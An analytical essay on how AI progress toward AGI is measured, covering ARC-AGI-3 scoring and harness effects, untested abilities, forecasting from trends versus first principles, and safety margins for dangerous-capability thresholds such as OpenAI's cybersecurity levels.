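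These replies work for claims about the tested tasks. If a system accurately retells a story a week after hearing it, it has remembered the story, even if it saved notes. But the tests use a few tasks to measure a whole ability, and the evidence that this works comes from testing people. Testers need to collect such evidence for machines too, for instance by checking whether success on one memory test predicts success on others. They can also fit the same statistical model to human and AI answers and see whether the test questions relate to the ability in the same way for both.

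### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a system could handle problems it had not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how language models made little progress on the test for years, until developers introduced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds.

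The foundation believes that leading models later trained on many similar puzzles, deliberately or not. In one test, Gemini 3 referred to the numbers in a grid by the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short games, 110 of them private. Without instructions, the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, identify the goal and plan a way to reach it. The games use no words or cultural symbols, and the private ones differ by design from the public ones so that training on similar games is less useful.

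The score measures how efficiently the player learns. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the system takes *a*, the system scores

min(1.15, *h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline on a level scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game can't exceed 100%.

ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. So when it says people can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

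The best AI score at the release in March was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's later *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own context management, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from one move to the next. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum effort.

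OpenAI had reported the same effect in July. Keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that the standard settings had made the model work out the game again at every move.

The standard result allows a fairer comparison between developers because every model gets the same simple interface. TNW criticises a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, two scores that came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

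The adapter result is the better estimate of what Astra can do. The human players could remember their thoughts between moves, so removing the model's earlier thoughts puts it at a disadvantage. The adapter's features are also general and give no hints about particular games. By contrast, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The adapter's features alone can't explain Astra's score, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two and reached only 38.3% on the easier public games.

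### What passing a test shows

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real-world situations.

ARC Prize designs each test around something that people can do and current AI can't. If AGI requires that ability, a system that fails the test isn't AGI, but passing removes only one objection to calling a system AGI. So now that a system has passed this test, ARC Prize can plan another without moving the goalposts, though critics might say otherwise.

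A pass is weaker evidence of AGI if systems without general intelligence could easily pass too. Suppose we give a new system a 5% chance of being AGI and assume that any AGI would pass. A pass raises that chance to about 10% if half of comparable systems that aren't AGI would also pass, and to about 51% if only one in 20 would. The history of the series supports the smaller increase, because reasoning models made great progress on the first two tests without ARC Prize considering them AGI.

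A pass can still refute a specific claim about what AI lacks. ARC Prize had expected that AI would need many more moves than people, even when it solved a game. But with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The March report also argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on knowledge of the subject. Astra's success in unfamiliar games counts against a strict version of this claim, unless its training included very similar games.

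Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, but the result does not show whether it learns as efficiently as people in general. The score counts moves but not the computation between them. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Abilities that tests barely cover

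*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) identifies the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these abilities. Burnell and colleagues also note that many good existing tests are public and therefore open to contamination.

Learning over months is especially hard to test. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person about 20 minutes at most. The memory tasks of Hendrycks and colleagues cover longer periods. One, for example, checks whether a system still applies an accounting standard that the user explained earlier in the week. But a new employee spends months learning which customers are difficult and which shortcuts cause trouble later. To test this, researchers would have to keep one system at work for months and compare it with new employees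 in the same job. Developers may replace the model before such a test ends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

Testers would also have to decide whether saved notes count as learning. Burnell and colleagues' approach would count them if the system performed well, while Hendrycks and colleagues consider external search a poor substitute for integrated memory. A long enough test could make this dispute less important, because if notes are a poor substitute, the weakness should be visible in the system's work after a few weeks.

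Social judgment counts for little in the ten-domain score. Understanding what other people believe is worth 2 points out of 100, and a few other tasks involve empathy and recognising emotions. In one sample question, the system must judge whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy. A system could answer this correctly and still misjudge when to interrupt a colleague or how hard to press in a negotiation. Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy includes cooperation, negotiation and persuasion, but these skills depend on how other people respond. A realistic test therefore needs repeated interactions with different people and must separate the system's skill from its partners' behaviour.

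Tests of whether a system can choose its own goals are also at an early stage. ARC-AGI-3 goes further than most because the player has to discover what counts as winning. But the model is told in the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, and the designers have already fixed the winning condition. A scientist choosing a research question has no such condition to discover. ARC Prize is exploring ways to test open-ended innovation, where a system might pursue a goal the testers had not thought of. Someone would then have to judge whether the goal was worth pursuing, much as METR's researchers rate the evaluations that models design.

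## Whether evidence from current systems applies to AGI of a different kind

Nearly every test described so far measures systems built around language models, but AGI might be built differently. Machine translation has already gone through such a change in design. Researchers spent years improving programs that translated phrase by phrase using hand-designed features. Neural networks then replaced these programs, and Steinhardt (2022) writes in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that most of the earlier work became obsolete. Even a thorough evaluation of the best phrase-based program would have revealed little about the neural networks that replaced it.

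### The continuity argument

People who predict AGI from the progress of current systems usually rely on three premises:

1. AGI will come from systems like today's.
2. The causes of past gains will go on working.
3. Whatever governs performance on the tested tasks also governs performance on the untested ones.

If all three are true, rising scores are evidence of progress towards AGI. If any of them is false, scores could keep rising without bringing AGI closer, or AGI could arrive with little warning from the scores.

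### Whether AGI will resemble today's systems

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists systems that people hailed as steps towards general AI, including the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this reasoning the first-step fallacy. It assumes that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in real AI, so any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Even if the monkey climbed taller trees each year and measured its height accurately, it could not reach the moon by climbing trees.

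Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models have this problem. In October 2026 he said that language had turned out to be easy to understand, unlike the real world, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old does without training, and that no car drives itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which use the current state of the world to predict the state that would result from an action the system is considering.

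LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports his estimate that all public text on the internet is about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, roughly what a child sees in four years. This comparison is weaker than it looks because much of what a child sees repeats what was visible a moment earlier, and people blind from birth develop general intelligence without sight. Leading models also learn from images and sound, and from attempting tasks. The lack of capable robots is better evidence of a gap, but it matters less for definitions of AGI that leave out physical skills.

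The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit rules and planning. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes an experiment at Tufts University with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces in the right order. A hybrid solved the three-block version 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the better of two robot-control models derived from language models. On a four-block version that none of them had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the other two always failed.

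These arguments don't show that language models can't lead to AGI. Dreyfus argues that early success doesn't guarantee reaching the goal, but it isn't evidence of failure either. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that making models larger will soon stop working. Mistakes that no person would make don't settle the question either. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* replies that people don't have a clean model of the world in their heads, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. A model may therefore make a silly mistake because its patterns are worse than ours, not because it lacks a whole faculty.

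The line between current systems and a different kind of system may also be blurry. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus as saying that GPT-6 Astra creates and manipulates symbolic world models in some of its most impressive work, and that he finds this vindicating. If that is accurate, a product descended from language models now has some of what he thought they lacked. AGI could then develop gradually from current systems and still differ so much from them that evidence about GPT-4 or GPT-5 no longer applies.

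### Whether the causes of progress will last

Marcus also doubts the second premise. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying that scaling laws are empirical observations, like Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), and not a property of the universe. Such a regularity can hold for decades and then stop, possibly without any sign in the past data. Transformer quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks AI has now returned to an age of research, with bigger computers.

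Steinhardt's history shows that progress has had different causes at different times. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 prices. Cheaper storage made it practical to learn from large collections of data. Faster hardware later made deep neural networks practical. These networks do worse than simpler methods when data and computation are limited, but far better when both are plentiful.

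He dates four such changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He thinks pure extrapolation is self-defeating, because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. He admits that his list probably has selection bias and overweights recent events.

The causes of progress have changed since then too. OpenAI's internal figures suggest that pretraining contributed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet scores kept rising because of reasoning and later training. The second premise, taken literally, was false for that period. A weaker premise may be enough, namely that developers find another source of gains when one runs out. Moore's law continued through several changes of chip technology in this way.

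But the weaker premise makes the first one harder to defend. If scores keep rising because developers keep replacing their methods, the systems that eventually reach AGI will probably differ from today's in important ways. The trend might then predict later systems' capabilities well, but studies of how current models work and fail would be a poor guide to what those systems are like.

### Whether tested tasks stand for untested ones

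When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra had solved open mathematical problems, some people took it as a sign that AGI was near. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, calls this the fallacy of composition, because it assumes that a system that is great at one kind of mathematics is great at everything. He adds that mathematics and programming are special cases because developers can check answers with software and cheaply produce huge numbers of practice problems with known correct answers.

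The names of benchmarks make the fallacy easier to commit. Mitchell points out that after models beat people on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", journalists wrote headlines claiming that computers read better than humans. The tests covered only a narrow version of reading, and models could often succeed by using statistical shortcuts.

The best reply is that models acquire abilities nobody trained them for. Steinhardt's example is GPT-3, which learned to translate although its developers had trained it only to predict text. A version with about 100 million parameters scored 5 on a standard measure of translation quality, and one with about 400 million scored 25. Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, whose games were designed to be unfamiliar. Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated too, which fits the view that many abilities have common causes.

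This reply is stronger for translation, which appeared in the training text, and for games, which a program can score, than for work that nobody can easily check. METR's tests of evaluation design are more relevant to that kind of work, and models have improved on them without yet producing anything METR's staff would use. The third premise therefore has fairly good support for checkable tasks but much less for tasks that depend on judgment.

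### Trends and first principles

Forecasts about AI have failed in both directions:

| Year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Herbert Simon: machines will be able to do any human work within 20 years | They couldn't |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne: computers will do relatively well where programmers can specify the problem | Language models do many tasks for which nobody wrote the rules |
| 2016 | *Business Insider*: 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 | The forecast failed |
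| 2025 | Epoch AI: some FrontierMath Tier 4 problems may resist AI for decades | AI had solved them all within about 14 months |

Mitchell attributes some of the overoptimism to the difference between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. People find seeing and moving easy only because evolution has made us very good at them. So when machines succeed at mathematics or chess, which people find hard, we can overestimate how soon they will do the things we find easy.

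In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) attributes overly pessimistic AI forecasts to forecasters' tendency to imagine future AI as a better version of present AI. For example, a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't include programming, mathematics or image generation.

He also criticises an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise output by only 0.7% over ten years. The estimate assumes that language models can affect about 20% of tasks, that automation pays off for 23% of those, and that it cuts their cost by 15%. Multiplying the three gives 0.7%. But the 20% is for existing language models, and if later systems could affect 80% of tasks, the same calculation would give 2.8%.

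Erdil thinks that extrapolating a trend is often the more reliable way to forecast progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do at all, or does very poorly, he prefers to reason from first principles, for example from how much computation and data the human brain needs for the task.

METR's time horizons are a test of the first method. In March 2025, when Erdil's essay appeared, the best model had a horizon of 59 minutes, and METR's doubling time was 207 days. Extending that trend gives about 6 hours by September 2026. Press reports put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, which the trend would have reached only in early 2028, about a year and a half late. That is a large error, but comparing models with the brain would hardly have produced any date for 40-hour software tasks.

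In early 2025, AI could barely do research mathematics. Erdil argued that scientific reasoning would be more exposed to automation than economists assumed, because evolution has given people highly efficient methods for perception and movement but not for scientific reasoning. According to *AI #189*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI had published solutions to 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics by October 2026. LeCun could still say at that point that robots lag behind children. This supports Erdil's prediction about which abilities would come first, but it is only one case, and rising scores on mathematics tests already pointed in the same direction.

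First principles are much less helpful for dates. Erdil starts from four conditions that would be enough to match the brain at a cognitive task:

- **Running the system:** about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, roughly the brain's estimated rate.
- **Training it:** about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, since a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30.
- **Data:** as much as a person receives in a lifetime.
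- **A good enough learning algorithm:** small enough to fit in the genome, and discoverable with fewer than 10<sup>45</sup> calculations, a physical limit on what evolution could have used.

He thinks developers already meet the first three conditions for most tasks. For the fourth, he assumes that the computation needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between what developers have already used and 10<sup>45</sup>. If they have used 10<sup>30</sup>, 15 such ranges remain. He expects the total to grow 1,000-fold by 2030, which covers three of them, so the chance of success is 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computation.

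The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10<sup>36</sup> calculations were certain to be enough, only six ranges would remain and the chance would be 50% before halving. The calculation is therefore a good reason not to be confident that AGI is far away, but it hardly narrows down when AGI will arrive.

### A test on past models

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether evidence from older models predicts newer ones. Once a benchmark is saturated, its scores can't rank the leading models, but transcripts of how they solved the tasks might. The study grouped models into six-month periods, usually with eight models in each, and used each group to predict the next.

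For every prediction, the researchers split the tasks into two sets. They counted a task as saturated if the three best older models had all solved it, and they used the rest to measure the newer models' actual capability. They gave the prediction methods only transcripts in which a model had correctly solved a saturated task, so the predictions had to be based on how the model solved it.

The most successful method used a language model to judge which of two correct solutions to the same task came from the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons between older models, whose capabilities they knew, to work out how to convert these judgments into a capability score.

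In the main test, on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 from assuming that every new model was as capable as the average older one. Three other methods, which used text statistics, embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) or scores for single transcripts, were not significantly better than that assumption.

The assumption is easy to beat because it ignores progress. In coding, the models of late 2025 were on average 1.2 units more capable than those of the previous half-year, according to the study's table of overall capabilities. Someone who expected the same gain again in early 2026 would have been off by about 0.14, which was also the judge's average error in coding. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judge had to predict capability on the harder tasks only, but they suggest the judge's advantage over a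 simple trend may be small.

The method failed on reasoning models. In mathematics, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 had an error of 0.24 on the three non-reasoning models of early 2025. Their error on the five reasoning models was 6.20, because they placed those models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On a task with a slope of 1, an underestimate of 2.5 units means predicting a 10% success rate for a model that succeeds 57% of the time. Hiding the written reasoning from the judges reduced the error to 3.37, but with only five models the difference could be due to chance.

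Extrapolating the 2024 trend would also have failed to predict the reasoning models' capability in mathematics. Average capability rose by about 0.4 units during 2024, and another rise of that size would have put the models of early 2025 at about −1.1, but the five reasoning models averaged +0.4.

Greater capability alone did not cause the failure. The judges' errors did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the best older ones, and in coding the judges beat the baseline on all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that evidence from current systems applies better to stronger systems of the same kind than to systems that work differently. But reasoning models are only one example of a change in how systems work, and the method was unreliable even without such a change. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of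 ten periods.

### What experiments on current systems can establish

Some findings about current systems will hold whatever AGI turns out to be like, because an experiment can prove that something is possible. Steinhardt describes small networks that learned their training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps but failed almost every new one. Their results on new examples suddenly improved after about 100,000 steps and were nearly perfect by a million. This refutes the claim that a network that has only memorised its examples can't go on to learn the general rule, though it doesn't show how often large models behave this way.

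Experiments can also show how a behaviour comes about, for example by removing one possible cause at a time. In the study of past models, hiding a model's written reasoning raised the judges' error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62, while hiding its use of tools made no difference. In cybersecurity, hiding the use of tools raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79. Such an explanation applies to later systems only if they share the mechanism, and here the result differed even between coding and cybersecurity. Researchers can have more confidence in an explanation that holds for several kinds of model.

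A success also sets a minimum for what later AI can do. If a model can do something today, people can still use it to do that next year, provided someone keeps it available. The minimum applies to AI as a whole, not to every new model. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests.

Experiments can rarely show that later systems will lack an ability. Even showing that one existing model lacks it requires strong elicitation and many trials. The failure of two robot-control models on a four-block puzzle is evidence about those two models, but a later one might succeed with more training or a different design. A claim about all later systems needs a reason that applies to all of them, such as a mathematical proof or a physical limit. A proof that transformers need a minimum number of layers to solve a certain problem applies to every transformer,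 but not to other designs.

Where experiments can't help, people usually compare future AI with current systems or with humans. The introduction to Steinhardt's series *More Is Different for AI* recommends thought experiments as a third point of comparison. A thought experiment can reveal a possibility that no current system displays, but it can't show how likely that possibility is. Steinhardt says that in his own predictions he gives about 70% of the weight to data and 30% to philosophical argument.

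### Precursor abilities and safety margins

Developers need warning of a dangerous ability before they build a model that has it, so they can test for precursor abilities, which a system would need before it could do the dangerous thing. To break into a company's network unaided, for example, a system has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it and move from one computer to the next. A precursor gives a reliable warning only if the dangerous ability depends on it, and a new kind of system might be able to skip a step that human attackers normally take.

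OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement work in a similar way. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, divides them into two stages. In the first, the model has to find out why a research experiment failed and write faster code for an OpenAI chip. In the second, it has to shorten the training of a small language model, improve a trained model on a fixed budget, and compete in machine learning contests. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for self-improvement. Thezvi calls the gain on the small-model test a huge jump and thinks it indicates how quickly AI can go from not very helpful to very helpful.

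A safety margin is the distance between the level at which a developer raises the alarm and the level that would be dangerous. It has to cover the progress made before the next test and while the developer prepares safeguards, as well as errors in measurement. If ability doubles every *d* months, the dangerous level should be at least

*m* = *e* · 2<sup>(*a* + *b*)/*d*</sup>

times the alarm level. Here *a* is the number of months between tests, *b* the number of months needed to prepare safeguards, and *e* the factor by which a test might understate the ability.

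Suppose a developer tests every two months, needs six months to prepare, and might underestimate a model's ability by a factor of two. The safety margin has to be about 4.5-fold if ability doubles every 6.8 months, and about 9-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. With a 9-fold margin, a developer worried about attacks that take a skilled person 40 hours would have to raise the alarm when a model can carry out attacks that take that person about 4 hours. A margin this wide also means the developer will restrict many models that turn out to be harmless.

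OpenAI's cybersecurity levels show how little time a margin can give. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards before release. Critical capability could open new routes to such harm, and also requires safeguards during development. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, just under seven months later.

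The developer in the example above needs eight months, so it would have been about a month late. OpenAI's usable warning was shorter than seven months, because the safeguards for Critical models have to be in place while a model is still in development. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, which leaves about six months. As a precaution, OpenAI had also classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and if that model was really below the threshold, the true interval was shorter still. But a developer can start preparing for the second level before it reaches the first. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how far apart the two levels are in ability, because both are verbal descriptions.

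Sudden jumps require a wider margin than one based on average growth. Among the models in the post-saturation study, the highest capability in mathematics rose by 0.7 units between the first and second halves of 2024, and by 1.5 units in the next half-year, when reasoning models arrived. A margin based on the first rise would have covered less than half of the second.

OpenAI has no level above Critical, though thezvi suggests it might need one for cybersecurity. In biology, GPT-6.2 Astra is still at High, but OpenAI has begun to prepare for Critical by developing four scenarios of how a model might cause harm. It can't tell precisely how far the model is from Critical in biology, because its own tests and an outside evaluator's give different results for how much the model improved on GPT-6 Astra.
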